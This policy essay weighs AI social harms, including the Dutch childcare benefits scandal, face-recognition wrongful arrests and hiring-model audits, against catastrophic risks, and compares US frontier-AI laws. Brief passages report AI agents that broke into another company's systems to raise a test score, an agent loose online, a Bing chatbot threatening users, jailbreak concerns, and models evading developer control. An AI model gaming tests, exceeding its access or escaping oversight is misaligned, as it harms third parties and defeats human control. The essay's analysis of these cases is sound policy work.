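Margaret Mitchell, another of the four authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who studies bias in face recognition, calls the people whom algorithms harm "the excoded". In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), she names three of them, Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, who were all falsely arrested after face-recognition searches.

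People may care more about these victims because they can be named. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to save one sick girl they have read about, but hardly notice a budget cut that will cause a few extra deaths in hospitals. Many economists treat this as a bias that policy should correct. They are probably right about prevention, because nobody can name next year's victims of either a biased hiring tool or a cyberattack.

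Compensation is different because Parks can ask the state to put right what it did to him, and a future victim cannot. The argument from present victims is therefore strong when it concerns courts, appeals and compensation, but weaker as a reason to spend most of next year's research money on bias.

A second argument concerns who the victims are. Legislators hear from people who vote, complain and hire lawyers, so they tend to underrate harm to people who do none of these things. If so, harm to these people deserves more weight than its political support suggests. But the same reasoning can also apply to physical harms, since a contaminated water supply hurts people most if they cannot afford bottled water or a few days away.

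### Structural violence

Buolamwini also rejects the idea that physical violence is the worst harm. In an extract from her book, reposted by AIPressRoom as *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, she relies on Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung's concept of structural violence.

Galtung (1969), in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, defined violence as whatever keeps people's actual physical and mental condition below its potential, which depends on the knowledge and resources of the time. Under this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was not violence, because it was probably unavoidable, but the same death today is, because the medicine to prevent it exists.

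He then distinguished violence committed by a person from violence built into the way a society distributes resources and power. A husband who beats his wife commits personal violence, but when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance, the violence is structural, and it makes no sense to look for a single culprit.

Buolamwini applies the idea to AI systems that deny people health care, housing or work, and writes that "AI systems can kill us slowly". If a hospital's triage software leaves a patient without treatment, the patient may die even though nobody attacked them.

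This seems right for deaths. If a triage rule and a cyberattack each kill 100 people who could have lived, it is hard to see why the cyberattack should count for more because someone carried it out. The idea is less helpful for a refused loan or job. Galtung admitted that "potential" is hard to define beyond the body, so he relied on whether almost everyone values the thing in question, a test that included literacy but excluded being Christian. Fair hiring passes that test only until people have to say what fairness requires, and American politicians disagree about that.

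The philosopher C. A. J. Coady criticised the concept of structural violence in 2008. A reply, *Structural Violence*, argues that a careful reading of Galtung answers each criticism. But even a complete defence of the concept would not show that social harm should come first. Galtung warned that an ethics concerned only with intended violence may catch "the small fry" and let the big fish go, but he added that attending only to structural violence would be the opposite mistake. Buolamwini avoids that mistake, since she supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

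### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch benefits office paid parents an allowance towards childcare and used a risk model to help choose which applications staff should examine. If officials found something wrong, they could stop the allowance and demand back everything they had paid, sometimes over a small error. Many parents ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

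The national data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the office's use of nationality and reported in July 2020. It later fined the finance ministry €2.75 million for three violations. The office had used applicants' nationality as an indicator in the risk model from at least March 2016 to October 2018. It had also used nationality in searches for organised fraud, and in two cases officials responded to a fraud signal by requesting data on every applicant of a particular nationality. The authority found both uses discriminatory.

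The third violation was keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. The office should have removed these in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The government disputed part of this account in a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, pointing out that the office had no data on ethnicity. It said that staff could see a second nationality on their screens, but that the authority had not found that they selected people by it.

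The authority established that the model used nationality unlawfully. It did not measure how many parents lost their allowance because of that indicator, and it may be impossible to do so.

The number of families harmed is better known. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the state had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report on the scheme, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400, so awards total nearly €1.8 billion before any claims for additional damage. About 14,740 of the victims, or about a third, had failed a quick first check, and officials recognised them only after a fuller review that included the parent's own account.

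The count may also be too high. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. The state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, called this incorrect and incomplete in a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The disputed cases involve parents who supposedly never answered the tax office's letters. Palmen argued that postal records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. She refused to reopen the cases because that would put parents through the whole assessment again.

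The victim count for the best-documented social harm from an automated system could be wrong by a factor of nearly two, and the software's contribution is even less certain. A parent counts as a victim if, for example, officials stopped the allowance without looking at the individual case. That could happen whether or not the model had selected the parent, so the 43,753 are victims of a harsh benefits system that used an algorithm. Even so, these uncertainties are much smaller than those about extinction, where the question is whether the chance is 10 percent or close to zero.

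### Arrests after a face-recognition match

A face-recognition search compares a photograph, often a poor still from a security camera, with a database of licence or police photographs and returns the closest matches. Suppose the software compares a thief's photograph with those of a million innocent people and wrongly matches one person in a million. The search will produce one innocent suspect on average, or ten if the software makes ten times as many false matches for people of the thief's race and sex.

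In 2019 Patrick Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When judging whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for White ones. The more accurate algorithms tended to have smaller gaps, so these figures do not describe every product, and certainly not every product sold today.

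How the police follow up on a match matters at least as much. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched an old licence photograph of him to the security video. Detectives then put his picture in a photo line-up, and a contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft picked him. Her choice added little to the evidence, because the software had already selected his photograph for its resemblance to the man in the video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey for a crime committed some 30 miles from where he was. Georgia police held Reid for most of a week over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited.

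The Washington Post published the widest investigation of such cases, *Arrested by AI*, in January 2025. Its reporters found at least eight Americans, nearly all of them Black, whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. They also obtained records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence. Basic police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos, would have cleared most of the eight.

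Eight is a minimum, since police often don't tell defendants they used the software. It is also very small for a country where police make millions of arrests a year. The cases are strong evidence that the harm is real and easy to prevent, but much weaker evidence that it is common.

### Audits of hiring models

Audits of hiring models usually use a method from older research on discrimination. Researchers write one application, change only the name or another sign of race or sex, and compare the model's scores, so any consistent gap must come from that change.

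In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five commercial and open models score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, and Black men lower than White men. The researchers estimate that gaps of this size would change an applicant's chance of passing a hiring threshold by 1 to 3 percentage points. Across ten million applications from the disfavoured group, a 1-point gap would mean 100,000 fewer reaching the shortlist.

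Other audits have found a different pattern. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) added realistic details to the task, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective. Models that had seemed fair in simpler tests then showed gaps of up to 12 percent in interview rates. Where gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The 2026 audit of fourteen models found that only the oldest favoured White applicants.

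Employers often promise that a person makes the final decision. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested that safeguard by asking 528 people to choose between applicants with advice from a simulated AI. Participants chose applicants of each race about equally often when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed its advice in up to 90 percent of cases.

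These experiments give good reason to test hiring tools before employers use them. They are weaker evidence that AI hiring harms the people with the least power, because the disfavoured group changes with the model and even with the wording of the task. They also mostly test general-purpose chat models, whereas outside researchers don't have access to the products in lawsuits such as the one against Workday.

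### Is a certain harm a bigger harm?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments should deal with surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions before the risk of extinction, mainly because there is good evidence for these harms. They say researchers have documented the harms and proposed remedies, while forecasts involve more unknowns the further ahead they go.

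One objection is that certainty does not make a harm larger. By most people's values, eight known wrongful arrests in five years would not outweigh even a small yearly chance of 100,000 deaths.

One can accept this and still reply that evidence affects how much good a policy can do. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone. Anybody can check whether the wrongful arrests stop. If a government spends the same effort on reducing the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9, nobody will be able to tell whether it succeeded, and a useless programme could run for years. This is a good reason to promptly fix problems that are well understood and cheap to fix. But it is a reason to prioritise any harm that governments can measure, including many physical harms, such as car crashes.

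Richards and colleagues argue against focusing on extinction by a rogue superintelligence, but they do not rank social harm above physical harm. They accept that AI without superhuman abilities could contribute to the deaths of millions, for instance through a faulty system in control of nuclear weapons, and they want work on that risk to continue. People who quote them to oppose spending on defenses against cyberattacks or pathogens misapply their argument.

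### The comparison with climate change

One objection is that waiting for documented victims is the wrong policy for AI because it would have been disastrous for the climate. By the time anyone could attribute particular deaths to warming, decades of emissions were already in the atmosphere and would stay there.

Defenders can reply that scientists had very good evidence about the climate long before the damage was obvious. Charles David Keeling began measuring the rise of carbon dioxide in Hawaii in 1958. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the gas would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. The committee had a measured cause, a physical mechanism and a range for the result, while nothing comparable links today's AI models to extinction.

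The history of face recognition fits this reply. In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Guessing sex is a different task from identifying a suspect, but the study gave a warning before the first known wrongful arrests. Researchers on social harm have therefore also acted on forecasts when they could measure the underlying fault. By that standard, cases like Monterrey justify acting on AI-assisted cyberattacks now.

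Richards and colleagues also reply that an AI on its way to destroying humanity would have to pass a series of "checkpoints". For example, it would need people until machines ran the mines, power stations and chip factories, and everyone would see that coming. They conclude that society can wait until the signs appear before giving higher priority to preventing extinction.

This assumes that people act on the signs. Domino and Weedon (2026) point out in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that after the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment on the internet in May. The attack happened even though a warning had appeared inside the company best placed to understand it. The checkpoints also do not protect against a person who uses AI to make a weapon, because that person does not need an automated economy.

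### Who gets to name a risk

Jenny Domino, a legal scholar, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, draw a different lesson from the Hugging Face attack. The press wrote about a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI", but an independent investigation described several human decisions that had helped cause the breach, even though governance was outside its scope. Domino and Weedon argue that if the danger lies inside the model, the company that built it and the specialists who test it are the ones who should deal with it. Questions about who set up the experiment, and what they owe those it affected, then get much less attention.

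They make a similar point about an episode in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were worried that a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, might give users access to its cyberattack skills. Anthropic disputed the danger, and the government later lifted the restrictions without having set out a clear process or standard of evidence. Anthropic then published its own framework for rating how severe a jailbreak is, so even after the government had intervened, the company wrote the scale for judging future cases.

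Most AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which commit them to extra precautions when a model gains certain abilities. According to Silva, nearly all concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most contain no trigger for discrimination. A model could therefore treat Black users worse in housing or employment without setting off these precautions. Two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

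It is fair to suspect a company that defines the risks of its own products, but its interest in the definition does not make the definition wrong. Companies also know more than outsiders about what their unreleased models can do. Regulators should therefore decide what companies have to test for, and should be able to check the results, whether the tests concern pathogens or mortgages.

Some critics object to the word "safety" itself. In a speech, Vice President Kamala Harris extended the term to cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity, and many campaigners welcomed this. Brian Chen, policy director of the New York research institute Data & Society, thought it was politically clever but also a trap, and responded to the speech in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023).

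Chen draws the precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War, the Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising a right to safety from "lawless violence", which implied that violence within the rules was acceptable. Reformers ended up working on police procedure, and the modernised police forces went on to fill the prisons. Chen fears that AI campaigners will likewise win audits, standards and reporting requirements but lose the chance to ask whether employers should monitor their workers at all.

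The Dutch scandal supports Chen on this point. An audit might have removed nationality from the risk model, but it would not have stopped officials from demanding back a family's whole allowance over a small error, which is what ruined people. But campaigners also lose something when they give up the word "safety". When Britain dropped it from its institute's name in 2025, the institute's work no longer covered bias either. The broad label had at least given people who worry about discrimination some grounds for asking the government's testers to look at it.

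## The case against ranking harms by type

Some people think it is a mistake to choose between physical and social harm. They may argue that violating a person's rights is wrong whether or not anyone is injured, that the same faults cause both kinds of harm, or that social harms make physical catastrophes more likely. Each of these arguments can be right even if the others are wrong.

### Rights that do not depend on injury

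The Dutch data protection authority penalised the benefits office for unlawfully keeping records of people's second nationalities. It did not have to show that the records had cost anybody money.

People who argue from human rights want AI law to protect all those rights equally. They can appeal to the World Conference on Human Rights' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993), which calls on states to treat all human rights "on the same footing, and with the same emphasis". Life is one of those rights, so they can hold this view without playing down deaths. They reject only the idea that a harm should come first because it is physical.

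The EU's AI Act is the best-known law on this model. The European Commission's *Article 1* page says the Act's purposes include a high level of protection for health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The text published by the Council of the EU says harm may be "material or immaterial", including physical, psychological, societal or economic harm.

AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from a European campaign group, argues that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. Suppose the police could prevent one murder a year by jailing 50 innocent people for a night each. Someone who only adds up harm might accept this, but a defender of rights would refuse because the state may not use innocent people this way, even to reduce total harm.

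But rights that are protected together can still give way to safety. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) considers a government agency that wants to use face recognition against crime. The legal test is whether the system would reduce crime, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Privacy and equality take priority unless there are safeguards such as bias audits and oversight, in which case safety may take priority. The AI Act contains similar compromises. For example, it bans software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical and safety uses.

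The Act's deadlines for reporting incidents also depend more on scale and severity than on the type of harm. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a provider will have 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 days if someone has died, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of the law that harms people in several member states). A single violation of someone's rights therefore has the same deadline as a serious injury, and a provider could have to report a discriminatory system used across Europe faster than a death.

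Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, similarly argue that the Act as a whole puts severity first in practice, although it defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. Legislators asked how badly a use of AI could damage rights, health or safety, and considered its likelihood afterwards. If they had multiplied severity by probability, a very severe but very unlikely harm could have ended up in the lowest category.

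So even a law that protects everything together has to rank some things, and it lacks a common unit for doing so. Gasiola and colleagues note that the European Commission concluded it could not put a monetary value on the Act's effects on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes do so for individuals, and one EU court awarded a man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully sent his personal data abroad. That may be fair compensation, but it isn't a sensible basis for comparing the harm of such transfers with that of a broken leg.

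The argument from rights is convincing against a rule that physical harm always takes priority, but it is much less useful to an official who has only one investigator and must choose between two serious complaints.

### The same faults behind both harms

In 2023 Jan Brauner and Alan Chan helped draft and collect signatures for the statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Critics objected that it distracted from present harms. Brauner and Chan replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that extinction risk and present harms share root causes.

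One cause is that developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. An American health system wanted an algorithm to find the patients who most needed extra care, but it used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who uncovered the fault in 2019, estimated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

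The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a fault similar to the hospital algorithm's. They broke into another company's systems to get a higher test score. In both cases, people gave a system a measurable target that differed from what they wanted. The hospital algorithm discriminated as a result, and agents with the same fault could cause physical damage inside a power company's network.

Competition and weak accountability are the other main cause. Brauner and Chan give the example of Microsoft, which rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users. A company that rushes a release may skip tests for dangerous capabilities as well as for bias.

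They propose four remedies: public oversight of the computing power and data that go into AI, independent audits of AI companies, human control over critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation. Such a database might have helped before the Hugging Face attack, because an outsider who read a report of the agent seen online in May could have asked how it got online.

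The best evidence on how far AI ethics and AI safety share problems comes from *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which covers 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

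They then drew up lists of risks and remedies for each field. One of them read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's lists and then from the combined lists. An ethics paper that fitted a safety category counted as an overlap, as did a safety paper that fitted an ethics category.

Seven risks overlapped most:

- models that nobody can interpret or explain
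- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- models that fail when conditions change
- malicious use

The fields also shared several remedies, including audits, privacy protection, defences against misuse and ways of teaching models what people value.

This is good evidence that the fields work on related problems, but weaker evidence that one remedy will work for both. Ethics researchers usually want explanations that a rejected applicant can understand and challenge, while safety researchers more often want to see inside a model so that they can monitor and control it. A tool that does one of these jobs may be useless for the other. Auditors in both fields could have the same legal powers, access to models and duty to publish, but a test for racial bias will not reveal whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

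The researchers also had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. It rated 95.4 percent of the papers low on both scales. Another 72 papers presented the other field's concerns alongside their own with little discussion, 32 attacked the other field, and only 59 engaged with it and tried to combine the two sets of concerns. The researchers checked 272 of these judgements and agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figure is not an independent check. Even so, such errors are unlikely to account for so large a majority.

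None of the 59 papers that combined the fields were about making models robust against attack, compared with about a fifth of the papers on only one field. Many remedies may serve both purposes, but few researchers have tried to show that this one does.

Remedies for different harms sometimes conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can make models more biased against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. They deliberately excluded cases in which one field can gain only at the other's expense, so their study cannot show how common such cases are.

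The argument from common causes works better for powers and institutions, such as audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, than for technical safeguards, which researchers have to test one at a time.

### How social harm can make a catastrophe more likely

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dictatorship. He calls something a risk factor if it makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

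Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI was already a risk factor in this sense. In one of their examples, a social media company trains an algorithm to keep people on its site, and the algorithm promotes posts that make people angry because those posts keep them there. False and divisive posts spread, and users lose trust in their government and in each other. When a pandemic comes, more of them refuse vaccines or ignore a quarantine, and more people die.

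Suppose, for illustration, that a severe pandemic has a 1 percent chance each year. It would kill 10 million people if most of the public followed medical advice, and 12 million if distrust stopped many from doing so. Distrust would then cause an expected 20,000 deaths a year. If AI is responsible for a tenth of that effect, its share is 2,000 deaths a year, enough to matter in any budget. The argument needs an estimate of that share, but nobody knows whether it is a tenth, a half or almost nothing.

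The early steps are also less certain than they look. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithm to a chronological feed. After three months, they found no significant change in polarisation, and these users had seen more content from untrustworthy sources. Three months may be too short to undo the effects of years of use, but the experiment counts against the simple view that the algorithm is the main cause of polarisation.

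Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen diagram the routes by which present AI could lead to catastrophe. In their diagram, rivalry between states contributes to the most risks, but they call any comparison of the routes' importance speculative.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes the idea further. Most writers on the subject have imagined a *decisive* catastrophe, a sudden event such as a superintelligent system escaping control. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

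Her illustration is set in 2040. One path through it runs as follows:

1. Criminals learn to hijack poorly secured household devices and combine them into AI-run networks. Their attacks on power grids and communications become a little more skilful each time.
2. An AI-driven attack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
3. Financial markets crash, because automated trading and manipulation had already made them unstable.
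4. Riots break out. Years of deepfakes and disinformation have turned people against each other, which makes it harder to restore order.
5. Governments are too busy at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

A blackout is a physical harm, but social harms largely determine what happens after it. Kasirzadeh claims that the outcome of such an event depends on the condition of the society it hits. In August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Most had power again within two days, and there was little disorder.

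One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that countries now depend on each other much more, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent. Germany and Japan had lost whole cities by 1945 and were rich again within a generation.

Another objection is that nobody can track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring and run simulations. But until someone can say how close a society is to the threshold, almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse, so the theory gives little guidance. She also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one. She may be right, but that does little to show that the accumulative route is likely, since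 nobody has a reliable probability for the decisive route either.

This argument against ranking by type has a more basic problem. If misinformation matters because it makes pandemics deadlier, the final measure is still deaths, and a biased hiring tool that never contributes to a catastrophe would be given no weight. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. AlgorithmWatch suggests a longer chain, in which violations of rights erode democracy and leave it unable to coordinate against large threats, but it says the idea needs more empirical research. For now, the argument is a reason to worry more about disinformation, surveillance and insecure devices, but the case for fair hiring needs a different argument.

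### Who ranks when the law does not?

Budgets and legislative time are limited. If an institute has ten testers and forty projects, most of the projects will wait, even if the law declares all harms equally important. Such a law leaves the institute's director to rank the projects, without anyone having to defend the ranking in public. The director may pick the projects that are easiest to measure or that a minister has asked about.

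This should especially worry defenders of rights. AlgorithmWatch complains that people who focus on the distant future attract outsized resources, such as the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI alignment research. A group that thinks its opponents have most of the money should not want the best-funded side to decide the ranking.

The AI Act lets a provider exempt some systems in sensitive fields from the high-risk duties if the provider judges that they pose no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever calculation suits them. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously harming someone each time it is used, and people use it a million times a year. The company can truthfully report a tiny probability per use, although about ten people a year will be harmed. It may also avoid collecting data so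 that it can treat unrecorded harms as having zero probability.

One way to avoid ranking harms is to assign them to different agencies. A cybersecurity agency can protect water systems while an employment regulator investigates hiring tools. The AI Act partly does this by requiring the authority that receives a report of a rights violation to inform the public bodies that protect those rights. This arrangement makes sense where the work needs different skills and each agency already has clear powers.

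Dividing the work among agencies does not remove the ranking, because someone still sets each agency's budget and instructions, as the EEOC's change of policy showed. Problems can also fall between agencies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make this criticism of researchers who split the work into "you handle fairness, we handle alignment" and never ask how the parts interact. Kasirzadeh proposes that specialised bodies share data, as financial regulators do when they watch for a wider crisis, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. Sharing data would help find the gaps, but it would not settle a direct conflict between two agencies, such as one over scanning private conversations to find attackers.

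A better reply is to compare how much harm the next unit of effort would prevent in each category, instead of comparing whole categories. The table gives invented figures for the harm that each additional million dollars would prevent, measured in some agreed unit. The figures fall because the agency does the most useful work first.

| Spending | Cyberattack tests | Hiring-tool tests |
|---|---|---|
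| First million | 100 | 40 |
| Second million | 50 | 30 |
| Third million | 25 | 20 |
| Fourth million | 12 | 10 |
| Fifth million | 6 | 5 |

Suppose an agency has $5 million to spend. If it ranked cyberattacks first and spent everything on them, it would prevent 193 units of harm. Spending everything on hiring tools would prevent 105. The best plan, $3 million on cyberattacks and $2 million on hiring tools, would prevent 245. Although cyberattacks are the bigger problem in this example, the first million spent on hiring tools prevents more harm than the third million spent on cyberattacks.

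The same test can favour remedies that reduce both kinds of harm. If a million dollars for an incident database prevented 15 units of each harm, its total of 30 would exceed that of the third million spent on cyberattack tests. *AI Could Break Things*, an essay on AI policy, recommends measures of this sort, such as better air filtration, which would slow the spread of an engineered virus and also reduce ordinary flu. Another example is a quick way to appeal against unfair official decisions, which would help people whether or not an AI was involved. Such measures ease the conflict, although they still compete for money.

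The comparison needs a common unit, and rights do not have one. But the comparison can tolerate some disagreement. If a critic thinks the hiring figures should be half as large, the best split still puts two of the five million toward hiring. If the critic thinks they should be three times as large, hiring gets three million. People who disagree a great deal about how bad discrimination is may therefore disagree only a little about the budget. This depends on returns falling quickly as spending rises, and on someone being able to estimate those returns, which is hardest for rare catastrophes.

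Effort also cannot be divided finely between harms. A committee with time for one AI bill this year can compare two bills by what each would change, which is better than comparing all physical harm with all social harm, but the side whose bill loses gets nothing until next year.

Defenders of rights have another reason to object, because the method would let an agency ignore a clear violation whenever the money would do more good elsewhere. One compromise is to fund a minimum level of enforcement for every basic right, then direct the remaining money to wherever it would do the most good. Somebody would still have to set the minimum, and one high enough to protect every right properly could use up the whole budget.

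## How laws, government institutes and AI companies have ranked the two

Lawmakers usually rank harms implicitly, through definitions that determine what companies must test for and report, and through the dates when duties take effect. Since 2025, three US states have imposed new duties on developers of the most capable AI models concerning mass deaths and very large losses. In the same period, Colorado dropped a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination before it took effect, and the EU postponed most of its rules for AI in hiring, credit and welfare.

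### The bill that California's governor vetoed

The American definitions derive from SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors.

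Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. A final clause added other comparably grave threats to public safety, but the definition did not mention discrimination.

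Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The bill would have covered a huge model that answered questions about parcel deliveries but not a small one that decided who received medical care. People who put social harm first make much the same complaint. But Newsom also worried about burdening the industry, and the law he signed a year later kept the bill's focus on catastrophe and dropped most of its burdens.

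### What counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, publish the results of their assessments, report major incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Each company decides what to promise in its framework, and the law holds it to those promises. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation lists the law's duties in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) and argues that transparency alone is not enough.

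Under SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must come from a single incident, which leaves out harm that builds up over many small events. It must also come about in one of these ways:

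- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators had agreed to amend it, and the March 2026 amendments replaced its central definitions with California's. The threshold is now more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, caused in the same ways as under California's law. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, according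 to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a national version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill keeps California's numbers but changes the rules on weapons. For weapons, it counts any assistance that is "not publicly available", whether or not an expert could have given it, and it adds cyber weapons to the list.

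| Law or bill | People killed or hurt | Damage | Help with weapons | Cyberattacks | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million, except for CBRN weapons | CBRN | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Serious crimes by a poorly supervised model; comparable grave harms |
| SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | CBRN, expert-level help | Only without meaningful human oversight | Unsupervised murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control |
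| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | CBRN, help not publicly available | Without meaningful human oversight, or through help with a cyber weapon | As in SB 53 |

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act also have the same exclusions. A developer does not have to count information that people could find in substantially similar form outside an AI model. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

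Social harm is left out mainly because of which routes to harm are listed, and only partly because of the numerical thresholds. Suppose employers across the country used one frontier model that wrongly rejected a million disabled applicants, who lost $2 billion in wages between them. Even if a court treated the wages as property and the rejections as one incident, the harm would be excluded because discrimination is not a listed route.

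Many physical harms are left out for the same reason. If a frontier model miscalculated a dose and killed 60 hospital patients in one night, these laws would not cover the deaths, because nobody would have made a weapon, committed a crime or lost control of the model. A model that stole $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency without supervision would qualify, even though it hurt nobody. The FRONTIER Act's definition of property includes intangible property but excludes falls in the value of shares. These laws therefore give priority to very large, countable losses that come from weapons, crime or loss of control, rather than to physical harm as such.

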